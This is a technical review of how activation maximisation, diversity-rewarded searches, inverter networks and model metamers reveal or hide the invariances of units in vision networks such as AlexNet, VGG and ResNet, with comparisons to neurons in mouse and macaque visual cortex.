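A search on Unit A gains 8 points for every head it adds, so it ends up with a picture that scores four times as much as a real bird. A search on Unit B can produce a similar picture by a different process. Until the sum reaches the cap of 10, the search strengthens every faint head in the noise at once. Two half-drawn heads worth 5 points each are enough to reach the cap. The unit's gradient is then zero, so it doesn't push the search to finish either head or add a body.

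Only Unit B tolerates occlusion, but the pictures alone don't reveal this difference because both units produce scattered heads. Hiding the body cuts Unit A's response to the whole bird by a third, and hiding the head cuts it by 44%.

Each of the three properties distinguished earlier can be tested directly on a photograph, by checking whether the score stays about the same:

- Sufficiency: crop the photograph to the head. Both units fail, since the head alone gives A 8 points out of 18 and B 8 out of 10.
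- Hiding: cover any one part of the bird. B passes and A fails.
- Arrangement: cut up the photograph and move the pieces around. Both pass.

A unit can keep responding when any one part is missing, even though no single part is enough for its full response. A fragmented reconstruction is a poor test of whether the arrangement of parts matters, because the number of parts changes along with their positions. Researchers have since shuffled pieces of real photographs, which keeps the contents fixed.

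### Do the extra copies count?

Removing copies can help show whether real class units behave more like A or like B. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already tried this on AlexNet in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They produced images by artificial evolution, using a program that randomly altered images and kept those the network assigned to a class with the highest confidence. In the most successful version, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Such formulas easily produce repeating patterns, so they alone might explain the repetition in the images.

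To find out, they removed some of the repeated elements by hand. The network's confidence then fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies had been contributing, as they would for Unit A. Removing a few copies would have made no difference for a unit like B, already well above its cap.

A small drop in confidence could correspond to a large drop in the class unit's output, because the confidence is a probability computed by softmax. Near 100%, even a large change in the output barely moves the probability. If the other class scores stay the same, the output drops by about 4.6 when confidence falls from 99.99% to 99%, and by about the same amount when it falls from 99% to 50%. The result favours A over B, but it doesn't show how much each copy raised the output, or whether later copies added less than earlier ones.

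In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues took the repetition as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned global structure should assign less confidence to an image with many pairs of fox ears. Two years later the same three researchers started their searches from the average of fifteen similar photographs, obtained coherent scenes, and concluded that networks do learn global structure.

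The pictures don't support either conclusion very firmly. An average of fifteen similar photographs already contains a rough layout and colour scheme, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and a unit that ignored layout would not push the search to remove it. The change in conclusion mostly shows how strongly the apparent answer depends on how one runs the search.

### A prior that permits a ninth head

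Mahendran and Vedaldi say of their own smoothness penalty that it "only encourages smoothness". In their formula, adding a part to the picture changes the sum that the search minimises by

$$r - \frac{C\,\Delta f}{Z}$$

where Δ*f* is the rise in the unit's output, *r* is the extra penalty for the part's colours and edges, and *C* and *Z* are the constants from before. The part is worth adding whenever this number is negative. But because the penalties are local, *r* is about the same for the ninth head as for the first. For a unit like A, Δ*f* is the same too. If the first head was worth adding, so is the ninth, and the search can carry on until it runs out of space or steps.

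A prior that favoured whole geese would make *r* much larger for a goose with two heads, or for a head with no body. Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior does not do this, so the absence of whole geese from their pictures is weak evidence that the unit's activation doesn't depend on whether a goose is whole.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem in terms of probability. Maximising a score *f* minus a penalty λ*R* amounts to finding the highest point of the probability density

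$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

and in a space with many dimensions the highest point can be quite unlike a typical sample. A coin that lands tails 60% of the time illustrates this. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 tails in a row, yet a typical sequence has about 60. Zhou and colleagues call the pictures at such peaks "super-stimuli": they activate a feature extremely strongly but don't represent what normally activates it. They add that the picture mixes the preferences of the feature with those of the penalty.

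### Newer methods that avoid the repetition

Repeated patterns also appear in reconstructions from networks newer than AlexNet. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested two later forms of activation maximisation on newer convolutional networks and transformers. One optimises the image as a combination of spatial frequencies. The other, MACO, also fixes the strength of those frequencies at values typical of photographs. Both produced highly repetitive images.

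Görgün and colleagues dropped the maximisation. For a class unit, their method takes 50 photographs of the class and records how strongly each channel in several layers responds at every position. It sorts each channel's values from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. The search then alters a noise image until its sorted lists match the averages. A picture with nine heads would have too many high values in any channel that responds to heads, so the method discourages copies unless the photographs also contain them. In a study, 58 participants rated its pictures much better than those from the older methods.

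Sorting a list of values discards their positions. The method therefore controls how much of each feature the picture contains, but it controls where the features go only through deep channels that cover large patches of the image. This may be why Görgün and colleagues still report trouble with complex spatial arrangements, and unrealistic structure in a picture of a Persian cat. A bigger limitation for the question of invariance is that the number of heads comes from the photographs, not the unit, so we can't tell from a tidy picture whether nine heads would have excited the unit more.

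Görgün and colleagues' measurements of the older methods are more useful here, because they bear on whether fragmented pictures strongly excite the units they were made for. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned only 29% of MACO's pictures and 21% of the other method's to the class that the search had aimed for. Across five networks, MACO's figure ranged from 9% to 66%. These figures don't prove weak excitation, because a picture may excite its target unit strongly and another unit even more strongly. But the team also compared outputs directly for 90 units in the middle of ResNet-50. On average, the pictures from both older methods excited the units less than the 50 real images that excited each unit most. That is a demanding comparison, and it didn't include class units or Mahendran and Vedaldi's networks. Still, it suggests that a picture from activation maximisation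 may not excite its unit as strongly as the best photographs do.

Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns from photographs how to turn noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. At every step of that process, their method also pushes the image towards a higher value of the chosen feature. The aim is to draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta f(x)\big)$$

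where *p* is the generator's distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the feature counts.

Unit A shows how β affects repetition. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that *p* is 10<sup>30</sup> times lower for a picture of nine scattered heads than for a whole bird. The nine heads score 54 points more. At β = 1 this multiplies their density by *e*<sup>54</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is too little to make up the difference, so the samples show whole birds. At β = 2 the same unit multiplies it by about 8 × 10<sup>46</sup>, which is more than enough, so the samples show nine scattered heads.

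Zhou and colleagues studied features of DINOv3, a recent vision network. These features are patterns of activity that a second trained network extracts, not single units. The researchers tuned each method to produce pictures with comparable activations. Over 100 features, activations averaged 16.5 for MACO's pictures and 16.2 for the diffusion pictures, but four human raters gave the diffusion pictures an average of 2.9 for clarity on a scale from 1 to 4, and MACO's only 1.9. Pictures that excite a feature about equally can therefore look very different, depending largely on the search method. However, the features responded to things like wing-shaped patterns, and the raters judged clarity rather than counting fragments, so the result applies to whole geese only by analogy.

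A strong prior also has drawbacks. Görgün and colleagues point out that a generative model makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. For Unit A, a good diffusion prior would replace the nine heads with a single natural-looking bird, hiding the fact that nine heads score four times as much. Clean pictures are easier to understand than fragments, but they are no better as evidence about occlusion.

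### The best case for the original reading

The fragments are still meaningful. In the 2014 experiments, the evolved images with regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the thousand ImageNet classes, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as similar to the figure for natural images. People who didn't already know the class would not have recognised most of these images. So, at least for AlexNet, an image can reach the confidence of a real photograph without containing a coherent object.

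The repetition also appears in AlexNet and the VGG networks, in searches that began from noise and from photographs, and in much newer networks with different methods. These are too many settings for it to be a quirk of one optimiser.

Even the gradient explanation supports part of the original reading. A search turns a stray smudge into a second head only if a second head raises the score. If a head counted only when it sat on a neck above a body, an isolated smudge would produce no useful gradient, and the search would not develop it. The picture therefore fills with copies only if the unit responds to parts whether or not the rest of the animal is in place.

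At the end of their paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the fully connected layers as invariant to "large variations in the object layouts". This describes the fragments better than "occlusions and pose changes". Some disordered images strongly excite class units, which could not happen if the units matched a rigid template. But a picture with several geese is poor evidence of how much the score drops when a fence post partly hides a goose, because the other geese could keep the score up.

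## Searching on purpose for different images

When Mahendran and Vedaldi ran four searches for one unit, they got four different wheels. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the searches that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues ran from several random starts in 2009 usually ended in the same picture. The number of different pictures is a poor measure of how much variation a unit tolerates, so these results don't show that the wheel unit tolerates more than the earlier units did. Searches can produce several pictures because they get stuck in different places, and they can produce the same picture every time even for a unit that would respond almost as well to many others.

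### Many good images, one best image

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain the second case with a type of neuron known since the 1960s to be tolerant. The primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in the brain, contains simple cells and complex cells. Both respond to stripes of a certain width and angle. A convenient test image is a Gabor patch, a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edges. Its phase is the position of the stripes within the patch, measured as an angle, so a shift of 180° swaps light and dark. A simple cell responds only near its preferred phase, whereas a complex cell responds at every phase.

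The standard model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two Gabor-shaped filters whose phases are 90° apart and adds the squares. For a patch with phase θ, the two outputs are proportional to cos θ and sin θ, and

$$\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$$

so the response is the same at every phase. Random starts may be good enough for this model, because no phase is better than any other and each search can stop at a different one.

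David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered complex cells, had proposed a different model, in which a complex cell pools the outputs of several simple cells with different preferred phases. If those preferences are a little uneven, the response varies with phase. In the version Cadena and colleagues simulated, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at all phases but has a single peak. Four of their six searches from noise ended at that peak, so anyone who saw only the resulting pictures could easily mistake the complex cell for a simple one.

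The uneven model probably describes trained networks better, since Lenc and Vedaldi found that exact invariance almost never occurs in them. A better optimiser would reveal less of such a unit's tolerance, and a perfect one would reveal none, because it would return the single best image every time.

### A reward for being different

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images together. For *n* images, the search maximises

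$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i) + \lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first sum is the unit's total response to the batch. The second is a natural-image prior, in which *P* is the image's probability according to PixelCNN++, a network trained on photographs to predict each pixel from the ones before it. The last term is new and rewards the search in proportion to *d*, the difference between the two most similar images in the batch. The procedure also fixes each image's overall contrast, so the search can't raise the score just by making the stripes bolder.

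Rewarding the smallest difference between any two images spreads them over the whole range, while rewarding the average difference over all pairs can leave some of them identical. For example, six images for an ideal complex cell could form two clusters of three identical images at opposite phases, or they could be spaced evenly around the full cycle, 60° apart. The phase difference averaged over the 15 pairs is 108° in both cases, so rewarding the average does not favor separating identical images. (Cadena and colleagues state that the clusters have the higher average, but the two arrangements are equal on this measure.) The smallest difference is 0° for the clusters and 60° for the even spacing, so rewarding it favors the even spacing.

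The constant λ sets how much weight the search gives to variety among the images relative to the response they produce. For the simulated complex cell, λ = 2 spaced the six images evenly in phase, while higher values produced images that excited the cell much less. In real networks, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand, Cadena and colleagues tried a series of values from 0.02 to 20.48, each double the one before. For each unit, they kept the largest value at which the batch's average response stayed above 90% of the maximum.

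They chose the 90% threshold by inspecting the images and the curves, so it is a convention, as any threshold for the ≈ sign would be. It applies to the batch average, not to each image, so a batch with five images at 100% and one at 45% would still pass.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced a similar reward at about the same time in *Feature visualization* (2017). According to Cadena and colleagues, the main difference is that the reward in *Feature visualization* compares the textures of the images.

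### What the random starts had missed

The main results come from VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-VD-16, particularly the 256 units of its layer conv3_1. Cadena and colleagues compared the smallest difference between images in a batch with and without the reward. The reward increased this difference at least twofold and up to a hundredfold while the units kept more than 90% of their response, which shows that random starts had missed a lot of variety.

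The hundredfold figure is a ratio, however, so it can be large because two ordinary searches ended in nearly the same image, making the denominator tiny. Suppose two units both reach a smallest difference of 10 with the reward. If random starts gave 5 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second, the gains are twofold and a hundredfold, even though both units tolerate the same amount of variety by this measure. The gain measures how badly random starts performed, which is the question here, but it doesn't rank units by tolerance.

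Cadena and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same architecture with random weights and found much less variety at the same loss of response. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain the variety, and most of the tolerance comes from training. This control is more informative than Mahendran's comparison with a random network, whose pre-images had no parts to compare, because the trade-off between response and variety exists in both trained and random networks and can be compared directly.

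The difference *d* is the distance between two images' codes in the convolutional layer just before the unit. The images in a batch therefore give the unit different inputs but produce about the same output. As in the first section, a code can change in any direction perpendicular to the unit's weights without affecting its score. This measure can underestimate a unit's total tolerance, because varying something the earlier layers already ignore doesn't increase *d*. It can also be large for two images that a person would barely tell apart.

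The batches showed two main kinds of tolerance. One conv3_1 unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. It tolerated changes in the position and angle of the grid lines and in the background colour, but not in the spacing of the lines. Cadena and colleagues call such units texture detectors. Another unit, a "shape detector", needed a circular shape in the lower half of its patch. It tolerated changes in the shape's size and colour but, unlike the first unit, not in its position.

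They tested the distinction by synthesising a texture twice as wide as the unit's patch, in which every possible crop should excite the unit. This worked for the texture detectors, but the shape detectors' response to the crops fell substantially. Across many layers, units that tolerated shifts more tended to tolerate local deformations less, a trade-off that would be hidden by calling a layer "highly invariant".

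The same texture experiment shows that synthesising an image in which every crop activates a unit can produce a repetitive picture that omits the pattern the unit responds to. One unit responded to a circular pattern with rays coming off it, but the image optimised for every position became a field of slanted edges without the circle. Many researchers visualise features by maximising a whole channel, which is close to this procedure and can cause the same omission.

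On average, early units in ResNet-50 allowed less variety at the 90% threshold than those in VGG-19, and ResNet-50 had hardly any of the texture detectors described above, although both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify about equally well. Conclusions drawn from AlexNet and the VGG networks therefore may not hold for representations in general.

These experiments cover only early and middle layers. In VGG-19 the study stops at conv3_4, and a unit in conv3_1 depends on a patch of only 24 by 24 pixels, which could contain an eye but rarely a whole goose in any pose. The experiments show that random starts can badly underestimate tolerance, but they can't show whether a class unit would respond to a front view of a goose.

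### Ten kinds of photograph as starting points

Facet visualisation, the main method of Nguyen and colleagues, does apply to the class units. It relies on varied starting images rather than a reward for difference. For a class unit, the procedure computes the code in AlexNet's seventh layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. It reduces each code from 4,096 numbers to 50, and then to a point on a flat map where similar photographs lie close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. The average of the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group becomes the starting image for one search.

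This search separated kinds of image that random starts had not. For the cinema unit, it produced the rows of seats inside and the façade outside, by day and at night. For the grocery store unit, it produced shelves of fruit, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For the pool table unit, it produced close-ups of balls on green felt and whole tables in dark rooms.

The researchers supplied ten different starts, so the resulting images might simply reproduce what they had put in. In some searches, though, the result clearly differed from the start. Searches for the bell pepper unit that began with a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one. In a variant of the method that draws on the validation photographs, the ostrich unit's groups included lizards, leopards, and a mixture of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet searches that started from images like these often still produced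 ostriches.

(The leopards are less mysterious than they sound. The variant uses the 1,000 photographs that excite the unit most. The validation set has only 50 photographs of ostriches, so at least 950 of the 1,000 must show something else.)

A search that moves away from its starting image shows that the unit's gradient can override that image. The search for the cinema unit starts from an interior and stays there, which is therefore some evidence that the unit responds to interiors. It is weaker evidence than the ostriches give, because the search may have stayed only because it was stuck at a local optimum. A score beside each picture would help a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet gave some of the grocery store pictures a higher probability of being a custard apple or a fig than a grocery store, so facets may differ considerably in how specifically they excite their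 unit.

The disappearance of the stuffing is also ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network may never have associated stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that the search moves towards them from many starts. The disappearance is evidence of what the unit needs only if the first explanation is correct.

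The hidden units in AlexNet's sixth and seventh layers behaved differently again. One unit in the sixth layer responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks, but searches starting from an average of faces and from an average of cars both ended with something like a turtle wearing goggles. Searches on another unit always produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. The synthetic images alone would make these units look much more selective than they are. The photographs show variety that deliberately different starting images failed to recover, much as the six searches on the complex cell mostly failed to reveal its tolerance for phase.

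In preliminary attempts, Nguyen and colleagues tried a penalty to keep each search close to its starting image in the network's code, but it brought no improvement.

### One tolerant feature or several separate ones

A more thorough search would not show whether the turtle unit responds to several unrelated things or to one feature they share, such as a round outline that vaguely resembles goggles. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods for tracing a response back to individual pixels, and neither settled the question.

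The same problem affects pose. One car unit might output 10 for a car seen from any angle. Another might take the larger output of two detectors, one for front views and one for side views, so it outputs 10 for either but only 3 for the three-quarter view in between. A search that rewards difference could return a front view and a side view for both units, even though only the first is invariant to viewpoint over that range. The front and rear views of the convertible that facet visualisation produced could likewise come from either kind of unit.

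The response to images in between distinguishes the two. Cadena and colleagues tried a simple version of this test on their early units. They averaged the pixels of each of the 15 pairs of images in a batch of six, restored the contrast and measured the response. Shape detectors still responded strongly to these averages. Texture detectors did not, but that doesn't mean they combine unrelated features, because averaging two grids whose lines are in different places gives a grid with twice as many lines, which is a different texture. Pixel averages are therefore only sometimes the right images in between, and they would be useless for two views of a car.

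*Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns a continuous family of images instead of a batch, and *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) refines it. A small network takes a pixel's coordinates and a variable, *z*, that works like a dial, and outputs the pixel's brightness. Each value of *z* gives one image, and a full turn leads back to the first. Training rewards a strong response to every image, similarity between images at neighbouring values of *z*, and difference between images at distant values.

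This design makes it harder to mistake responses to two separate features for a single tolerance. A family that connects one preferred image to an unrelated one would usually have to include intermediate images that excite the neuron only weakly, which lowers the average response.

Bashiri and colleagues tested the method on 36 simulated neurons with known tolerances, and it recovered those tolerances. They then applied it to a network that predicts the responses of 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques, using the 100 neurons that the network predicted best. Besides simple and complex cells, they found smaller groups, including neurons that respond to checkerboard-like textures and tolerate local changes in them. When they showed the image families to a second predictive model with a different architecture, its neurons responded at 89% of the level that its own image families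 produced.

That is a useful check on the model, but both models learned from the same recordings, and the monkeys never saw the synthesised images. Bashiri and colleagues say that recording artefacts could explain some of the groups and that only further experiments on the animals could validate them.

### Varied images shown to living neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, ran such an experiment in mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response and used the networks to synthesise images. The next day, they showed the mice these images while recording the same neurons.

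They started with the image that most excited a neuron's model and made 20 noisy copies of it. They then changed the copies to increase the smallest pixel difference between any two, as Cadena and colleagues had done with codes. Each copy had to keep at least 85% of the best image's predicted response, so strong copies could not make up for a weak one, as they could have if only the average counted.

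In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the predicted 85%. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because images found by searching on a model can reflect the model's errors as well as the neuron's real preferences. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* notes that, in general, such probes can be no more reliable than the model of the neuron they use.

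The warning in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) doesn't apply to a class unit in AlexNet, because a researcher can run the search on the network itself and see the exact score of every result.

The controls in the mouse experiment would be just as useful for artificial networks. They tested whether any image as close to the best image as the varied ones would work equally well. Ding and colleagues made images that were closer to the best image than any of the varied ones, but that differed from it in random directions. The neurons responded to these only 55% as strongly as to the varied images, and to similarly close patches of real photographs 63% as strongly. So the neurons tolerate particular kinds of change, rather than any change that is small enough.

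The variety might also have come from the search, so Ding and colleagues repeated the synthesis from pure noise, with retrained models, with a different measure of difference, with a different model architecture, and with the continuous method of Baroni and colleagues. The new images resembled the original ones for the same neuron much more than those for other neurons, and were about as varied as the originals. Mahendran and Vedaldi's scrambled geese were never tested this way, and the single milk can from centre-biased regularisation suggests that the geese's layout would have failed such a test.

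The varied images also gave Ding and colleagues a description they could test. For many neurons, one part of the patch kept the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part showed different crops of one texture. When the mice saw new images built from this description, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the original varied images. The figure was only 31% for images that treated the whole patch as a texture, a simpler description that someone might well have chosen by looking at the pictures alone.

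A similar test would work for the scrambled geese. If the goose unit responds regardless of layout, new pictures with the same parts in different places should activate it about as much as the old ones do.

Photographs would have been a poor substitute for the synthesised images. Ding and colleagues used their models to search 41 million patches of photographs, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the best image's response. 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches, which looked like the synthesised images but varied less. So a strong natural-image prior would probably have hidden some of the tolerance, as well as excluding strange images of no interest.

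The mouse neurons belong to an early stage of vision, and the tolerance that Ding and colleagues found is mostly for shifts of a texture. They expect three-dimensional pose to be harder and suggest using rendered scenes to study it. They also doubt that their definition of invariance, a response that keeps its size, suits higher visual areas. In the inferotemporal cortex of primates, a neuron's response often changes when an object moves or grows, but the ranking of its responses to different objects stays the same. Similarly, a class unit's score for a goose might drop by half when the goose is turned, yet remain far above its score for any turned duck. The unit would not be invariant by the definition in this report's first section, but it would still be useful for recognising geese.

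### Networks trained to invert a code

All the methods so far search for images one at a time or in small batches. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, an inverter, to reconstruct a photograph from its code in a single pass. They trained a separate inverter for each layer of a close variant of AlexNet, using ImageNet's training photographs. A trained inverter takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search on similar hardware.

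Training minimises the squared difference between the output and the original photograph, pixel by pixel. Many photographs can share nearly the same code, and the inverter can give only one answer for all of them. Suppose that a certain pixel is white (100) in half of these photographs and black (0) in the other half. If the inverter always answers 100, its squared error averages 5,000. If it answers 50, the error is always 2,500. The best answer is the average, and for the whole image it is

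$$\hat{x}(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \phi(x) = \phi_0\,]$$

the average of all natural images with the code φ<sub>0</sub>, weighted by how common they are. Where these images agree, the output is sharp. Where they differ, it is blurred. Blur therefore marks what the code leaves open, and one picture summarises an entire set of images that random starts could only sample.

The pictures from AlexNet's seventh and eighth layers were blurry but showed the right colours and the object in roughly the right place. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that high-level features are "much less invariant to color and pose than one might expect". They point out that their result is somewhat at odds with Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, which lost the colours and positions at the same depth.

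A code can fix the position of a flamingo even though a search on the same layer returns several flamingos in the wrong places. Part of the reason may be the loose match at *C* = 1, since the information about position could lie in the part of the code that the search failed to reproduce. The other part is that the two methods consider different sets of images, so a code can be informative about position among natural images and still be easy to match with an unnatural one. The inverter averages over photographs, and perhaps every photograph with that code has its flamingo on the left. A picture with five scattered flamingos may have nearly the same code, but it is not a photograph, so it doesn't count towards the average.

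Blur can have other causes, such as an inverter that is too weak. Dosovitskiy and Brox checked this by retraining the same architecture while also letting AlexNet's weights change, so that the code could adapt to reconstruction. The reconstructions from the fully connected layers were then much less blurry. A code of that size could therefore hold more detail, and the inverter could use it, so AlexNet loses the detail because it learned to classify.

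Correct details are harder to interpret than blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted three older, hand-designed descriptions of images, computed from greyscale photographs. Although the codes contained no colour, the inverters often coloured the sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because they had learned these colours from the training photographs. An inverter could likewise place an animal near the middle of the picture because most ImageNet photographs show it there. To be sure that a detail comes from the code, one would have to change that detail in a photograph and check that the reconstruction changes with it.

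A year later, the same researchers tried to remove the blur. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) illustrate the problem with a pattern of black and white stripes. If a reconstruction is perfect except that its stripes are shifted by one stripe's width, every pixel is wrong, while a plain grey image has only half the error. They kept a small penalty on pixel differences and added two others. One compares the reconstruction's code in a network with the original's, where a small displacement matters less. The other comes from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, and penalises images that look artificial.

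The reconstructions became sharp, and Dosovitskiy and Brox found rich texture, colour and position information even in AlexNet's class probabilities. But the sharper images were less useful for studying invariance. A blurred leg shows that the code doesn't determine where the leg is. A discriminator penalises blur, so the inverter has to draw the leg in a definite place, and a viewer can no longer tell whether that position came from the code or from what the inverter had learned about birds.

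The inverter also produces only one image for each code, and none of its penalties encourages variety. A diffusion model like the one Zhou and colleagues used produces a new image on each run because it starts from new noise. But the samples follow the distribution the generator learned. If only one goose photograph in a thousand shows the bird from the front, front views will be about that rare among the samples, even for a unit that responds equally to every view. Someone looking at fifty samples would probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit responds only to profiles.

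The inverters describe whole codes, but the eighth-layer result also has an implication for individual class units. If all 1,000 class scores stayed exactly the same when an object moved, no inverter could recover the object's position from them. So if the recovered positions are more than good guesses, at least some class units must respond to position. The changes may be very small, because an inverter can combine slight differences across 1,000 scores. For example, the goose score could shift by 1% as the bird moves across the frame, which would help an inverter but still count as invariance by Cadena and colleagues' 90% standard.

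## Whether people and other networks recognise the equivalent images

Suppose a network gives nearly the same scores to a photograph of a goose and to a synthesised image. If the two differ only in pose or style, a person should still recognise the synthesised image as a bird, and so should a second network trained on similar photographs. Searches for varied images don't establish how the images differ, and having people and other networks label them is a fairly direct way to find out.

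The test is most informative when people can't name the image. Either the search stopped before the codes matched, or the codes match and the network responds the same way despite a difference that people notice. The size of the mismatch shows which explanation is right. If it is tiny, most of the usual worries about the search no longer apply, because a biased search only affects which of the equivalent images it finds. It can't make a network give equal outputs to two images that the network distinguishes. A well-matched but unrecognisable image is therefore evidence that the equivalence is idiosyncratic to that network and doesn't depend on what it takes to recognise a bird.

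Passing the naming test is less informative than failing it. A network that copied its input would pass, because the only image matching a photograph would be the photograph itself. A jumble of goose parts would probably pass too, since most people would call it a bird. The test can therefore show that equivalent images differ in more than pose, but not that a unit is invariant to pose.

### How metamers are made and checked

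Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a large scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that matches a reference photograph's code in one layer of a network but can otherwise differ from the photograph. Making one is a form of inversion without a natural-image prior.

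The search starts from white noise and, like Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion, reduces the distance between the two codes relative to the length of the photograph's code. It runs for 24,000 steps, compared with their 300 or so, and halves the maximum step size every 3,000 steps. Feather and colleagues also changed how the search handles ReLU. A unit that outputs zero for the starting noise normally has a zero gradient, so the search can't use the gradient to activate it. They let the gradient pass through the ReLU in the layer they were matching, which made the match easier to reach.

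A metamer had to pass two checks before it was shown to people. First, the network's codes for the metamer and the photograph had to match better than chance on two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to put both images in the same one of 16 categories. These checks are lenient, because two codes can match better than those of random pairs and still be far from identical, but the correlations were generally close to 1. The remaining variation in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise, which would be surprising if failed searches had produced the unrecognisable ones.

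Because a match of a whole code carries over to later layers, a metamer from a late layer gives every class unit nearly the same output as the photograph. (In networks with connections that skip layers, Feather and colleagues matched only the stages where all the branches meet.)

### What people could name

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and clicked one of 16 icons, such as a bird, a boat or an oven. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. For each of the 400 photographs, a participant saw either the original or one metamer, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its source. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 89% of natural images correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better.

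Feather and colleagues first tested 22 participants on metamers from five standard networks, then 21 on metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and by the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, but the networks still classified them as accurately as the original photographs. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so they weren't consistently mistaking one kind of object for another.

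If a goose unit responds equally to a goose and to an image that looks like static, it is less selective than tests on photographs suggest. It may still be invariant to pose, because its equivalence set could contain both static and every view of a goose. But we can't use a sample from that set to list the poses the unit tolerates.

Feather and colleagues found that people also failed to recognise late metamers from self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, so class labels do not explain the failure. These networks are trained to produce similar codes for different crops of the same photograph. They learn some intended invariances this way, but they also acquire many unintended ones. Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained on "stylised" photographs, which make texture a less reliable clue. The metamers were no easier to recognise, so a preference for texture over shape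 is not the whole explanation either.

Feather and colleagues also repeated the test on AlexNet with Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties, adjusting the strengths to suit their pixel scale. The penalties made the metamers more recognisable, but still far less recognisable than photographs. The metamers' codes also tended to match those of the original images less well, and Feather and colleagues had to tune the penalties by hand to get metamers that passed their checks. In AlexNet's first layer, only 2 of 400 metamers passed with the strongest smoothness penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi controlled this trade-off with *C*.

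People may have idiosyncratic equivalences too. If researchers could search a person's visual system as they search a network, they might find static that only that person recognises as a goose. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently run this test, but they argue that a system can recognise objects without having so many idiosyncratic equivalences, because several changes to the networks greatly reduced them. This result doesn't show that people avoid them.

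They also suggest that the brain may keep pose, representing it and an object's identity in separate directions of the same code, which would allow "invariant classification without invariant representations". A class unit's weights permit the same arrangement in an artificial network. But a late metamer shows that the code beneath the class unit has lost the distinction between a photograph and static, so no later unit could recover it.

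### Adversarial training

The most effective of these changes was adversarial training. A standard network can change its answer when someone adds a tiny, carefully chosen pattern to a photograph, even if people can't see the pattern. Adversarial training looks for such patterns while the network is learning. At each step it finds a small perturbation δ that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

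$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label, *L* for the training loss and ε for the largest perturbation allowed. A common limit for ImageNet networks is ε = 3, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel, this equals changing every value by about 0.008, or 2 levels out of 255.

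People recognised metamers from the adversarially trained networks significantly better in every comparison. Networks trained with random perturbations of the same size didn't show the same benefit, so adding noise to the training images isn't enough. The benefit wasn't obvious beforehand, because adversarial training adds a missing invariance to small changes that people ignore, whereas metamers reveal a network's invariance to changes that people notice.

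Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were less recognisable than photographs. With only 16 choices, people can do better than chance even on severely distorted images, so the scores probably make the networks look better than they are. More robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but mostly because of the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

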